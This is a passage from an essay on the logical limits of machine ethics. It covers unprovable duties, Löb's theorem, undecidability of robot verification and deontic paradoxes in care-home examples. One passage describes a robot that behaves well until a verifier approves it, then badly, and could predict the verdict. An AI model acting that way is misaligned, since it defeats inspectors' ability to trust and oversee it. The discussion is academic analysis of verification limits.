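4. All the robot's premises are true in this model and O(a) is false. So O(a) does not follow from them, and a sound logic has no proof of it.

If a nurse asks for light and the robot switches on the lamp, the robot fulfils an obligation that it cannot prove. Unlike in Mrs Holm's case, no record is incomplete and no sensor has failed. The robot could have every fact about the building in its theory and still be unable to prove the obligation.

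### The nurse rule

A second rule makes the robot's own proofs part of the duty: *call the nurse if and only if you cannot prove that you must call the nurse*. Let N stand for "the robot ought to call the nurse". The rule is then

N ↔ ¬Prov(N),

where Prov now covers the robot's whole theory, including this rule. Gödel's numbering makes it possible to write such a formula.

1. Suppose the robot's theory proves N.
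2. The theory can check that proof, so it also proves Prov(N).
3. From Prov(N) and the rule, it proves ¬N.
4. It has proved both N and ¬N, so it is inconsistent.

A consistent robot therefore never proves N. This makes the right-hand side of the rule true, so the robot ought to call the nurse. If the theory is sound, it doesn't prove ¬N either, because ¬N is false. Suppose the code also contains the premise that calling a nurse is always permitted. The robot can then prove that it may call, and if it does call, it fulfils an obligation that it can't prove it has.

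The robot can work through the four steps above inside its own theory and prove "if my theory is consistent, then I ought to call the nurse". Detlefsen (1998) explains in *Gödel's theorems* that the proof of the second incompleteness theorem essentially formalises the same conditional for G. The theorem shows that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the robot cannot use the conditional to prove that it ought to call the nurse.

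A night nurse who trusts the robot's theory can complete the argument using the robot's own logic and one added premise, that the theory is consistent. She may believe this because competent people built the theory and it has never produced a contradiction, though she could be wrong.

Trying to repair the gap by adding the robot's duty, N, as an axiom makes the theory inconsistent if the rule refers to whatever the robot can prove at the moment. N is correct until it is added, but then the robot has a one-line proof of N, and the rule yields ¬N.

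If the rule refers only to the robot's original theory, the engineers can safely add N. They could also add the axiom that the original theory is consistent, from which the robot can derive N. But the enlarged theory has its own unprovable sentence, and a new rule that mentions the enlarged theory produces a new unprovable duty. However many axioms the engineers add, some such sentence remains as long as the theory stays consistent and a program can recognise its axioms.

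### What this does to the two conditions

Bringsjord and colleagues want robots to take only permissible actions and to perform all the relevant obligatory ones. The cases of the lamp and the nurse do not cast doubt on actions that a robot bases on proofs from a sound theory. But to fulfil every obligation by relying on proofs, the robot needs a proof of each one, and no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can provide all those proofs for every code that people could write.

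The robot can also violate the first condition, because omitting a duty is itself impermissible. If it ought to call the nurse, it does something forbidden by waiting for a proof. Bringsjord and colleagues can hardly deny that waiting is an action, since they give withholding pain medication as an example of an action that a code might classify as impermissible. In Horty's logic, too, an agent always takes one of its options, and doing nothing is one of them.

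An engineer might therefore require a proof of permission for waiting, as for any other action. This works for the nurse rule. The robot can prove that it may call but not that it may refrain, because that would amount to proving ¬N, so it calls. But the requirement fails for a slightly different lamp rule, which makes switching on the lamp obligatory if G is true and forbidden if G is false. Then "the robot may switch it on" is equivalent to G, and "the robot may leave it off" is equivalent to ¬G. A sound theory proves neither. The lamp will be either on or off, so the robot breaks the requirement whatever it does.

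Missing facts can produce the same deadlock without any mathematics. Suppose a patient has a dangerous infection, and the code makes an antibiotic obligatory if he has no allergy to it and forbidden if he has one. If the allergy field in his record is empty, the robot can prove neither that it may give the drug nor that it may withhold it.

Bringsjord and colleagues would have the robot stop and ask. This is right for the empty field if somebody who knows the patient answers quickly. It can also work for the lamp and the nurse, since people who trust the robot's theory can see what the robot ought to do and can give it an order rather than a new axiom. But the method then depends on the people as much as on the proofs, and the robot has to notice that there is something to ask.

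A robot notices a missing permission when it is about to act, but it has no similar occasion to notice a missing obligation. When Mr Lind lay on the floor beside his broken mattress sensor, the robot had no planned action to check, so nothing prompted it to ask anyone what it should do. To catch every such duty, it would have to ask about every action it was not taking.

The robot also has to establish that it will not reach a verdict. Bringsjord and colleagues write that we know a formula is unprovable when we have found a counter-model. Programs that look for counter-models usually build finite ones, but no finite model satisfies the ordinary axioms for whole numbers. In the lamp case, the robot would find neither a proof nor a counter-model, and it would keep searching until a time limit stopped it.

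Writing the policy of asking into the ethical code creates a further problem. The rule might be "if you cannot prove that an act is permitted, you ought to ask", or ¬Prov(P(a)) → O(ask). To derive the duty to ask, the robot must first prove that it has no proof of P(a). An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so proving that even one sentence is unprovable would also prove the theory consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A robot that reasons with such a theory can therefore never prove that it ought to ask, if this rule is its only reason for asking.

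Engineers can avoid this by putting a time limit in the rule, such as "if ten seconds of searching have produced no proof, ask". The robot can observe whether ten seconds have passed without a proof and add that fact to its premises. It will sometimes bother a nurse with a question that it could have settled with slightly more time, but this seems a minor drawback.

### Why the robot cannot vouch for its own proofs

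The designers might also want the robot to prove that whatever it proves permitted is permitted. In symbols, this principle is a list of formulas, Prov(P(a)) → P(a), one for each act a. It has to be a list because the theory cannot define truth for its own language. Alfred Tarski proved this for arithmetic, as *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) recounts.

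Löb's theorem limits when a robot can prove the principle. Martin Hugo Löb proved the theorem in answer to Leon Henkin's question about sentences that assert their own provability. It states that if a theory with enough arithmetic proves Prov(A) → A, then it proves A. So a robot can prove "if I prove that lifting Mrs Holm is permitted, then it is permitted" only if it can already prove that lifting her is permitted.

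Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists four ingredients from which the theorem follows:

- If the theory proves B, it also proves Prov(B).
- The theory proves Prov(B → C) → (Prov(B) → Prov(C)).
- The theory proves Prov(B) → Prov(Prov(B)).
- There is a self-referential sentence L for which the theory proves L ↔ (Prov(L) → A).

Now let A be "the robot may lift Mrs Holm", and suppose the theory proves Prov(A) → A. It can then prove each of these lines:

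1. L → (Prov(L) → A), which is half of the fourth ingredient.
2. Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(A)), from line 1 by the first two ingredients.
3. Prov(L) → Prov(A), from line 2 and the third ingredient.
4. Prov(L) → A, from line 3 and the supposition.
5. L, from line 4 and the other half of the fourth ingredient.
6. Prov(L), from line 5 and the first ingredient.
7. A, from lines 4 and 6.

The proof contains nothing about Mrs Holm's condition or lifting. If a theory proved the general principle for every act, the same seven lines would show that every act is permitted, including those the code forbids. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove the principle for every act.

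The result is particularly strange for acts that the code plainly forbids. Suppose the robot has proved that it is forbidden to end a patient's life support. If it could also prove the principle for that act, it could prove that it has no proof that ending life support is permitted, which would again prove its own consistency. So even after proving that the act is forbidden, the robot cannot prove that it will never find a proof that the act is permitted.

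### Acting on somebody else's proof

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) examines what this means for a machine that may act only after verifying a certain sentence. He adapts most of his cases from work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff.

In one of Weaver's cases, the machine has an assistant that reasons in the same formal system. A care-home robot might, for example, leave long proofs to a server. The server reports a proof that the robot may lift Mrs Holm. The robot now has Prov(A), but it needs A, and Löb's theorem blocks the general step from Prov(A) to A. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it knows how the check will turn out. In another case, the machine has a short argument that a proof exists, but the proof is too long to write out. Weaver concludes that the machine "cannot even trust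 itself".

People can fix both cases by changing the robot's licence so that it may act on a proof of Prov(A) wherever it may act on a proof of A. This is safe if the theory is sound. The robot doesn't have to prove soundness, because the people who grant the licence take responsibility for that assumption.

Weaver shows that this repair leaves other cases unsolved. The machine might prove "A, or A is provable" without proving either half. Either half should justify the act, but neither licence applies. The machine might also need to prove a statement about every whole number. It may be able to prove each instance separately, and even prove that it can do so for every number, yet be unable to prove the general statement.

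Every consistent theory of the relevant kind has this last problem. Such a theory can prove that each of these sentences is provable: "proof number 1 is not a proof of 0 = 1", "proof number 2 is not a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. If the proof a sentence mentions doesn't end in 0 = 1, a calculation shows this. If it does, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including that sentence. A theory that could go on to prove the general statement, that no proof is a proof of 0 = 1, would prove its own consistency.

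Weaver's remedy is to let the machine act on sentences that are assertible, meaning that they have a perfect rational justification. His system lets one infer from A that A is assertible, but it omits the general principle that whatever is assertible is true. It also uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every sentence is either true or false. With these restrictions, the system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, and it is consistent if the underlying arithmetical theory is sound. A robot allowed to act on assertible sentences could accept the server's report. It could also act in the case of "A, or A is provable", because A is assertible either way.

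*A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (2025) restores part of what Weaver left out. Anyone who has proved that A is assertible may infer A, but the system still does not contain the general statement "if A is assertible, then A". A robot using this logic could conclude more about its own reasoning, but people would still have to decide whether assertibility is a good enough standard for lifting a patient.

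Another option is to stop requiring proof before the robot acts. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) report Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's obstacle does not affect agents that reason with probabilities, and sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. A care-home robot could treat the server's report as very strong evidence. People treat a colleague's calculation this way, but this approach gives up the certainty that attracted Bringsjord and colleagues to proof.

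### Self-reference in logics of knowledge and duty

The same pattern can arise when the operator stands for knowledge or obligation instead of provability. Ahrenbach shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief become contradictory once an agent can reason about sentences that refer to themselves. For example, the usual logic of belief contains the principle that nobody believes a contradiction. The agent believes this principle too, so by Löb's theorem it believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach proposes two logics with weaker axioms that avoid the problem.

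Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's logic uses the standard notion of knowledge, so it stays consistent only because its formulas cannot refer to themselves. Adding self-referential duties to Horty's logic would also make it inconsistent, because a doubled "ought" in his logic is equivalent to a single one and an agent never ought to bring about a contradiction. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, from Bringsjord's group, presents the ability to reason about self-referential statements as a strength of the deontic cognitive event calculus, but any logic with that ability has to weaken one of the other ingredients to remain consistent.

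A robot can still run limited checks on its own moral logic. Designers could give it a monitoring module that tests a logic on sample formulas, using a theorem prover to search for proofs and another program to search for counter-models. The module might reject any logic in which A → O(A) is provable, since that would make everything that happens obligatory. It might also require O(A) → ¬O(¬A), so that duties never conflict. Suitable programs will settle every test if the logic is decidable, but otherwise a test may never finish. Passing the tests shows that a logic avoids some known faults, but does not prove that all its theorems are true.

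### Do practical codes need arithmetic?

A robot can miss a duty because it lacks facts, whatever logic it uses. The lamp rule, the nurse rule and Löb's theorem affect only theories that contain arithmetic or have comparable expressive power. SDL and Murakami's logic, both decidable, are propositional, so their formulas cannot refer to numbers or to the robot's own proofs. None of these three affects the hospital example of Bringsjord and colleagues or the codes that Furbach and colleagues check with Hyper.

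The general method needs a more expressive language. Bringsjord and colleagues want a hospital robot's vocabulary to include "all the standard arithmetic functions", and their formula for Asimov's First Law needs quantifiers such as "every human".

Researchers who formalise whole ethical theories have also chosen powerful logics. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) expresses Kant's categorical imperative in a deontic logic with conditional obligations and implements it in Isabelle, a program for building and checking proofs. Isabelle then looks for proofs or counter-models for sentences that a Kantian theory should or should not imply. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) formalises an argument by the moral philosopher Alan Gewirth in higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties as well as things. Automated provers helped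 uncover hidden issues in Gewirth's argument, so the extra power has practical uses.

Quantifiers alone do not make Gödel's theorems apply. In a home with forty residents, engineers can replace "every resident" with a list of forty names. The theorems also do not apply to some kinds of arithmetic. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that the theory of whole numbers with addition but without multiplication is complete and decidable. Much of what a care robot calculates, such as the hours since the last dose or the number of tablets left, needs only addition and comparison. However, mixing such arithmetic freely with other vocabulary can make the combined theory undecidable.

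The lamp and nurse rules are also very artificial. No ethicist would make a lamp depend on an unprovable sentence, and no care home would accept the nurse rule. The examples refute the claim that a robot with a rich enough theory can prove all its obligations under every code, but they leave open whether it could do so under a sensible one.

The rule about asking is harder to dismiss, because codes for people often include instructions for cases of doubt. "If you can't establish that it is safe, ask" is good advice for a new nurse, but a robot that reasons with arithmetic could never derive the duty to ask from the rule's literal form. Engineers can quickly solve that problem by putting a time limit on the search, but they can't solve the problem of Mrs Holm's record that way. In a care home, a robot will probably miss many more duties because of empty fields than because of unprovable sentences.

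## Moral choices that no algorithm can settle

A duty that cannot be proved in one theory may be provable in a stronger one. But a robot could not work out all its duties even if it were free to use any theory or method. Computability theory, the study of what programs can compute, shows that for some families of questions, no program can correctly answer every question in the family. A moral choice can depend on such a family of questions.

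### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve this problem.

Suppose somebody had written a program H that always answers correctly. A programmer could then use H to write a program D, which takes the text of any program B as its input:

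1. D uses H to find out whether B stops when it runs on its own text.
2. If H answers yes, D enters an endless loop.
3. If H answers no, D stops.

If D stops when run on its own text, H must have output that it doesn't stop, and if D runs forever, H must have output that it does. H is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

Half of the problem is easy, because anyone can run B and answer yes if it stops. But if B is still running after a year, it may stop later or run forever.

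No single method can determine whether every program will stop, but people can often prove that a particular program does. A program without loops always stops, and so does a decision procedure for SDL. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) therefore interprets the theorem too broadly when it takes it to mean that machines cannot determine in advance whether they will find a solution or search indefinitely.

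### Four dilemmas at a railway switch

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) construct a moral choice based on the halting problem, after introducing three simpler dilemmas.

Sometimes an agent must choose the lesser of two evils, and neither choice is simply right. For example, a runaway trolley is heading for a group of children, and the agent can divert it only onto a track where it would badly injure some workmen.

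**Lack of predetermination.** The switch now points to an empty track, where the trolley will slow down harmlessly. A notorious villainess stands beside the switch, ready to turn it towards the workmen, and the agent can stop her only by shooting her. At that moment she decides to give up evil. The agent ought not to shoot but cannot foresee her decision.

In another case, the agent has insufficient information. The villainess does pull the lever, but the switch has rusted and won't move. Shooting her would again do needless harm, but the agent doesn't know about the rust.

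**Incomputability.** The railway repairs the switch and orders an automatic control for it. The software was written by the villainess, an engineer who seems to have repented. She delivers the control in person and hands over the full source code. A robot guard must decide whether the software could ever send a train onto a track closed for workmen, and must keep her in custody if it could or release her if it couldn't. One option is clearly better, the robot has all the information, and nothing depends on chance or free will.

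The engineer also promises that her software is fast, with a running time that grows at most in proportion to the length of its input. This excludes endless loops, so it might seem to remove the halting problem as well. Englert and colleagues prove that it doesn't. Take any program B and any input y, and write control software that works as follows:

1. It reads a series of signals and counts them.
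2. It simulates B on y for that number of steps.
3. If B stops within those steps, the software sends the train towards the workmen. Otherwise it keeps the train away from them.

This software always finishes quickly, but a series of signals can make it deadly if and only if program B eventually halts on input y. A robot that could correctly judge all control software could therefore solve the halting problem.

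Undecidability is a property of the whole family of cases. For any single piece of software, the right answer is either "release" or "detain", and a program that always prints that word gets it right. The theorem is that no single program is right about every piece of software. Every robot guard fails on infinitely many, because if it failed on only finitely many, its makers could add a list of those cases with the correct answers, and the guard would then be right about all of them.

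The guard can at least avoid releasing a guilty engineer by keeping her in custody while it tries every series of signals in turn. If the software is malicious, the guard will eventually find a deadly series. If the software is harmless, the search never ends and the innocent engineer stays in custody for life.

In some of these cases, too, the robot has a duty that it cannot prove, although this time no rule mentions proofs. Suppose a sound theory could prove that every harmless piece of software is harmless. The robot could then decide every case by searching for such a proof and for a deadly series of signals at the same time, since one of the two would always turn up. But no program can decide every case, so some harmless software cannot be proved harmless in the theory. With such software, the robot ought to release the engineer but cannot prove that it should.

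Englert and colleagues admit that the situation is artificial. They do not say how often such cases would arise or whether a human guard would do better. A real railway would have more than two options. It could let the engineer go and refuse her software, or fit a mechanical lock that keeps trains off closed tracks whatever the software does.

Englert and colleagues draw legal conclusions mainly about weapons. A soldier who breaks the laws of war faces punishment, and a producer whose goods lack their promised properties owes compensation. With an autonomous weapon, it may be unclear whether the producer or the owner is liable. They fear that a government could cite the halting problem to excuse a killing as provably unavoidable. This would be a poor excuse, because the theorem does not show that any particular failure was unavoidable.

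They support a ban on autonomous weapons. For intelligent machines in general, they recommend a registered custodian who is responsible for any harm, tamper-proof logs like those of flight recorders, and type approval like that required for cars. For approval, a producer would have to submit a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification.

### Inspecting a robot

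An inspector who has to approve a care robot has much the same task as the robot guard. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result to nearly everything an inspector might want to know about a program. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide from a program's text, for all programs, whether the program has it. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) concludes that guarantees of "aligned" behaviour in AI systems can never be total.

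Rice's theorem is about programs that turn an input into a result, but a robot keeps running and has to react promptly to one situation after another. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) proved a version of the theorem for robots in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*. Their proof extends observations from *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021).

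In their model, a robot repeats one cycle forever: it reads its sensors, computes and acts. Each cycle takes at most a fixed number of instructions. The robot's behaviour is the set of all endless sequences of readings and actions that it could produce, and it has a property, such as acting ethically, if every one of these sequences does. A property is non-trivial if some robots have it and others don't. The theorem also requires the property to be "regular", which means two things:

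- If a sequence violates the property, it still does so after an initial period of idling.
- If idling forever violates the property, it still does so after an initial period of activity.

Ethical conduct seems to be regular, since an hour of rest or work beforehand doesn't excuse hitting a resident or neglecting her forever. The rule "The robot keeps still for its first ten cycles" is not regular, because adding ten idle cycles at the start would make any robot comply. An inspector can check this rule by simulating ten cycles for every possible series of readings.

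Wiedermann and van Leeuwen prove that if a property is regular and non-trivial, no algorithm can decide for every robot, given its program, whether the robot has that property. To prove this, they construct a robot that simulates a program B on an input y in the background, a few steps per cycle.

- If idling complies with the property, take a robot that violates it. Build a new robot that idles until B stops and then behaves like the violator.
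- If idling violates the property, take a robot that complies. Build a new robot that behaves like it until B stops and then idles forever.

In both cases the new robot violates the property if and only if B halts, so an algorithm that could decide whether any given robot violates the property would also solve the halting problem. The construction requires robots that can simulate any program, either on board or through an outside computer.

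Even a verifier that watches the robot as well as reading its program can't always tell whether the robot will behave ethically. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen consider a verifier that confronts the robot with situations of its choice, stops after a finite time and gives a verdict, which must not depend on the situations it chose. The robot can follow the verifier's progress, so it could behave well until the verifier approves it and badly from then on. Approving this robot is wrong because it then behaves badly, and rejecting it is wrong because it then behaves well forever. The proof doesn't assume that the verifier is a program, so it also applies to a panel of experts who work this way.

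The trick fails if the inspectors keep their verdict secret, unless their method is an algorithm. In that case, the robot could run a copy of it to predict the verdict. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a program of this kind.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also conclude that their results rule out "ethical governors", components that stop a robot from acting unethically while it runs. This seems too strong, because a governor only has to judge the next action, not everything the robot might ever do. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that checks each output of an AI model with a second program, the judge, and replaces any output the judge rejects with one it accepts. If the model and the judge always finish running, the filter releases only outputs the judge accepts. The filter takes extra computing time, and somebody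 has to write the judge. Every situation must also have an acceptable substitute, and in a care home standing still is not always acceptable.

### Robots that come with a proof

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, doubts that Rice's theorem applies to moral machines. The theorem covers what a program computes, not how long it takes, and a machine that deliberates too long in almost every emergency is hardly moral. Fox accepts that this objection leaves the question open and doesn't show that it is decidable. Requiring speed doesn't seem to help much, because all robots in the Utrecht model respond within a fixed time and the villainess's software is fast, yet no algorithm can determine whether each of them is moral.

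Fox makes a better point, that people build their machines and do not have to judge arbitrary ones. An inspector can refuse any robot that arrives without a proof of good conduct. Checking a proof is mechanical and always finishes. Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems from parts and operations that already have proofs, and Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also call for methods that make a system correct by construction.

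An inspector who requires proof of good behavior will turn away some well-behaved robots. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen note that no program can even list exactly the robots that have a given regular, non-trivial property. If all of those robots had proofs in some sound system, a program could list them by listing the proofs. So whatever sound system the inspector adopts, some well-behaved robots have no proof in it. Rejecting them seems acceptable, since a manufacturer can often redesign a robot to make a proof possible.

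Updating the robot raises the problem again. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that, for certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can decide in general whether a system's next change will preserve its safety. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute. But a manufacturer could keep a changing robot certified by installing only updates proven to preserve its safety, though this would exclude some harmless updates.

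Real robots have finite memories, so an inspector could in principle try every case, but there are too many to try in practice. Melo and colleagues calculate that a network with an input of L bits has 2^L possible inputs. For 300 bits, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a single camera image has far more bits. Gumbau Mezquita adds that a certificate covering every possible finite configuration would again require deciding an undecidable question. However, a care home that buys one model of robot doesn't need such a certificate.

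### Rules in a simpler language

Engineers can also write the ethical code in a language simple enough for an algorithm to work out what follows from it. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, surveys how much computation this takes in different logics. Two newer systems are the causal logic of duties in *A logic for instrumental obligation* (2025) and the "lightweight deontic logic" in Engesser and Ciabattoni's *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026).

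| Logic | Difficulty of a typical decision problem | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | Undecidable | Stenseke |
| A fragment of "sees to it that" logic used to build deontic versions | Undecidable | Stenseke |
| Dynamic logic, about the effects of actions and programs | EXPTIME-complete | Stenseke |
| Many possible-worlds logics | PSPACE-complete | Stenseke |
| Input/output logic, in which norms turn facts into obligations | NP-hard or co-NP-hard, up to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy | Stenseke |
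| Causal logic of instrumental obligation | NP-complete | *A logic for instrumental obligation* |
| Lightweight deontic logic | NP-complete | Engesser and Ciabattoni |
| A defeasible deontic logic, whose rules allow exceptions | Polynomial time | Stenseke |

Only the last logic in the table has a known algorithm whose running time always grows moderately with the length of the formulas. EXPTIME-complete problems need exponential time in the worst case, and so does every known algorithm for the remaining decidable problems. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

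Logics that need less computation can express less. The defeasible logic applies "ought" only to simple sentences and their negations. Engesser and Ciabattoni allow no obligations containing "and" or "or", which blocks Ross's paradox but also excludes the rule "the robot must give penicillin or the substitute". An engineer could instead use one letter for "gives an antibiotic" and specify separately which drugs count.

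They also study how a system should choose when it is unsure of the facts. In their example, a self-driving car ought to move right for an ambulance but must not do so if a cyclist is there. They propose writing the second rule as "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist", so that it depends only on what the car believes. Finding the best choice is then a standard optimisation problem for which programs exist, provided that all the rules have this form, the car's beliefs are true, and every option is consistent with the rules and facts. But a car that wrongly rules out a cyclist could hit the cyclist while obeying the new rule.

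A simple rule can also depend on a fact that is hard to establish. "If the software is malicious, keep the engineer in custody" needs only propositional logic, but the robot still has to find out whether the software is malicious.

### When the time runs out

Even a decidable question can take too long to answer. Suppose Mrs Holm falls ill at night and the robot has one minute to decide whether to give her a drug. Its code obliges it to give the drug if no combination of the substances in her body, counting the drug, would be harmful, and forbids it otherwise. The robot's records are complete. Its prover checks the combinations one by one, writing one line of proof for each, at a million lines per second.

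With 25 substances there are 2^25 − 1 combinations, about 34 million, and the proof takes 34 seconds. With 26 there are about 67 million, and the proof takes 67 seconds. Suppose there are 26 substances and every combination is harmless. The robot ought to give the drug and a valid proof exists, but when the minute is up the robot has checked only 60 million combinations.

The robot breaks its duty if its rule is to withhold the drug without a proof, but it no longer acts only on proofs if its rule is to give the drug when it has found no danger so far. It could ask a nurse, but it would have to leave her enough time to answer. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more substances.

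The robot could do the work in advance, while Mrs Holm is well, and store the result, but a new prescription would make it out of date. It could also check only pairs of substances, just 325 for 26 substances, but three substances may be dangerous together even if every pair is safe. Stenseke finds such trade-offs between the best decision and a feasible one throughout ethics and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. His results mostly concern worst cases, so they don't rule out robots that decide well on most nights.

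Any robot that must decide by a deadline needs a default action in case time runs out. Fox imagines a self-driving bus with twenty schoolchildren on board and less than a second to choose. It can stop by hitting a cyclist at 30 km/h or by hitting a car full of elderly people at the equivalent of 65 km/h, or it can drive straight over a 400-metre drop. If its default is to keep driving while it looks for a proof, it will go over the drop with the children on board.

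## Broken duties and conflicting duties

SDL is not a safe moral logic for a robot, even one with complete records and unlimited time. Schema 3, which rules out conflicting obligations, leads to a contradiction in two situations that arise in any care home: somebody breaks a rule, or two rules require incompatible things.

### Jones does not operate

A contrary-to-duty obligation arises because somebody has broken another obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* (2022) includes the example "If you have hurt your friend, you should apologise to her". In 1963, Roderick Chisholm showed how much trouble these obligations cause with an example about a man who ought to help his neighbours. Bringsjord and colleagues moved the example to a hospital. Let s be "Jones performs life-saving surgery" and t be "Jones tells the patient that he will".

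1. O(s). Jones ought to operate.
2. O(s → t). It ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient.
3. ¬s → O(¬t). If he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬s. He doesn't operate.

This case is plausible, and Bringsjord and colleagues would bet that it has happened in some hospital. Deriving the contradiction in SDL takes four more lines.

5. O(s) → O(t), from line 2 by schema 2.
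6. O(t), from lines 1 and 5.
7. O(¬t), from lines 3 and 4.
8. ¬O(¬t), from line 6 by schema 3.

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Let K be "it ought to be that the robot switches off the life support". Line 7 implies "O(¬t) or K", since an "or" sentence is true if either side is true. Line 8 rules out O(¬t), which leaves K. The same two steps work for any sentence in place of K, so every act becomes obligatory, forbidden and permitted at once.

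This is the worst possible result for a robot that may do whatever it can prove is permitted, because it can now prove that everything is permitted. The robot itself has done nothing wrong. Bringsjord and colleagues concede that their two conditions do not cover situations that are already immoral, and that even if robots never fail ethically, the people they work with will. Suppose a care home's code requires the night nurse to turn Mr Lind at two o'clock, to record the turn if she does it, and not to record it if she doesn't. If she forgets to turn him, a robot reasoning in SDL could prove that it may give Mrs Holm penicillin.

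Since SDL is decidable, engineers could make the robot test its theory for contradictions and stop when it finds one. But then the robot would stop whenever a nurse missed a round, which is when the residents need it most.

Lines 2 and 3 are both "if" sentences, but they are symbolized differently. Giving them the same form removes the contradiction but makes one of them follow from another line. If line 2 becomes s → O(t), it follows from line 4 alone, because a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. If line 3 becomes O(¬s → ¬t), it follows from line 1, and so does the opposite instruction, O(¬s → t). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the general pattern, with the formulas either inconsistent or not independent of one another, although the English sentences are plainly independent. The second change also leaves O(t) in place, so Jones ought to announce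 an operation he will not perform.

Some logicians attach times to obligations instead. That works well for apologies, which come after the offence. It seems less helpful with Jones, who has to speak or keep quiet before the time for operating has passed.

### Ranking the worlds

A more thorough repair introduces a new operator. O(B|A) reads "given A, it ought to be that B". It relies on the ranking of worlds that can also define SDL's ideal worlds: O(B|A) is true when B holds in all the best worlds among those where A holds. In Jones's case, a suitable ranking from best to worst is:

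1. He operates and tells the patient.
2. He operates without telling her.
3. He neither operates nor tells her that he will.
4. He tells her that he will operate and doesn't.

In the best world he operates, so O(s) is true. In the best world where he operates, he tells her, so O(t|s) is true. In the best world where he doesn't operate, he keeps quiet, so O(¬t|¬s) is true. These can all be true even if he doesn't operate, and none of the sentences follows from the others.

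After the repair, "given that Jones doesn't operate, he ought not to tell her" and "Jones doesn't operate" no longer imply that he ought not to tell her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* traces both halves of the contradiction to inferences of this kind, which detach a plain duty from a conditional one. O(t) came from a conditional and another duty, and O(¬t) from a conditional and a fact. The ranking keeps detachment from duties, so O(t) is still true, but drops detachment from facts. Engesser and Ciabattoni identify the loss of detachment from facts as the weak point of logics based on rankings.

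For a robot to reach a verdict about tonight, its designers must decide which facts to put after the bar. The natural choice is the facts that nobody can change any more, but the logic has no rule for deciding when it is too late to change them. If Jones is still in the canteen at nine and could be in theatre by ten, the robot should treat the operation as his duty and perhaps remind him. If the patient's last chance has gone, it should take ¬s as given.

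Rankings also allow exceptions. "Given a request, the robot ought to open the curtains" and "given a request from an undressed resident, it ought not to" can both be true. But a logic that allows such exceptions also blocks some harmless inferences. The robot cannot derive a duty to open the curtains on request on a Tuesday from the duty to open them on request, because Tuesday might be an exception. Logicians can add assumptions about what is normally irrelevant, but someone has to defend them.

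### Pain relief without permission

Duties can also conflict when nobody has done anything wrong. In *Think and Do the Right Thing*, Scheutz and Malle describe a robot that looks after a largely immobile person at home. It must keep her pain as low as possible, and it must get permission from a remote supervisor before giving any medicine. One morning she is in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot has information that the drug would be harmless, but it cannot reach the supervisor because the wireless connection is down.

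1. ¬permission → O(¬give)
2. pain → O(give)
3. ¬permission
4. pain
5. O(¬give), from lines 1 and 3.
6. O(give), from lines 2 and 4.

Schema 3 makes lines 5 and 6 contradictory in SDL, so every statement again follows from them. Scheutz and Malle point out that the six lines are contradictory only given a further principle, such as "ought implies can" together with the rule that two obligations add up to an obligation to do both. Logicians can drop such principles. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic, for instance, an act can be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction. The robot's theory is then consistent, but the robot must still either give the drug or withhold it.

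Scheutz and Malle suggest that "ought implies can" might resolve the robot's dilemma. Since the robot can't obtain permission, it has no duty to obtain it, and so it may also drop the ban on giving medicine without permission. The last step doesn't seem to follow. A pharmacist who can't reach a doctor has no duty to reach her, but still shouldn't hand out morphine without her approval.

In practice they rely on a procedure in their robot architecture, DIARC. A component called the action manager compares each planned action with a list of impermissible ones. If it finds a match, it searches for another action or a new plan. If there is no alternative and the robot has a moral reasoner, the action manager uses it to judge whether breaking the rule would be less bad than keeping it. The robot then performs the forbidden act or abandons the task, and stores a record it could later use to justify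 its choice to the supervisor. The order of steps is sensible, but the moral reasoner still needs a standard for comparing pain with disobedience.

Such conflicts may not be rare. Scheutz and Malle note that when doing something and not doing it would each harm somebody, a robot faces a dilemma as soon as a person orders it to act or not to act.

### One rescuer and two people in danger

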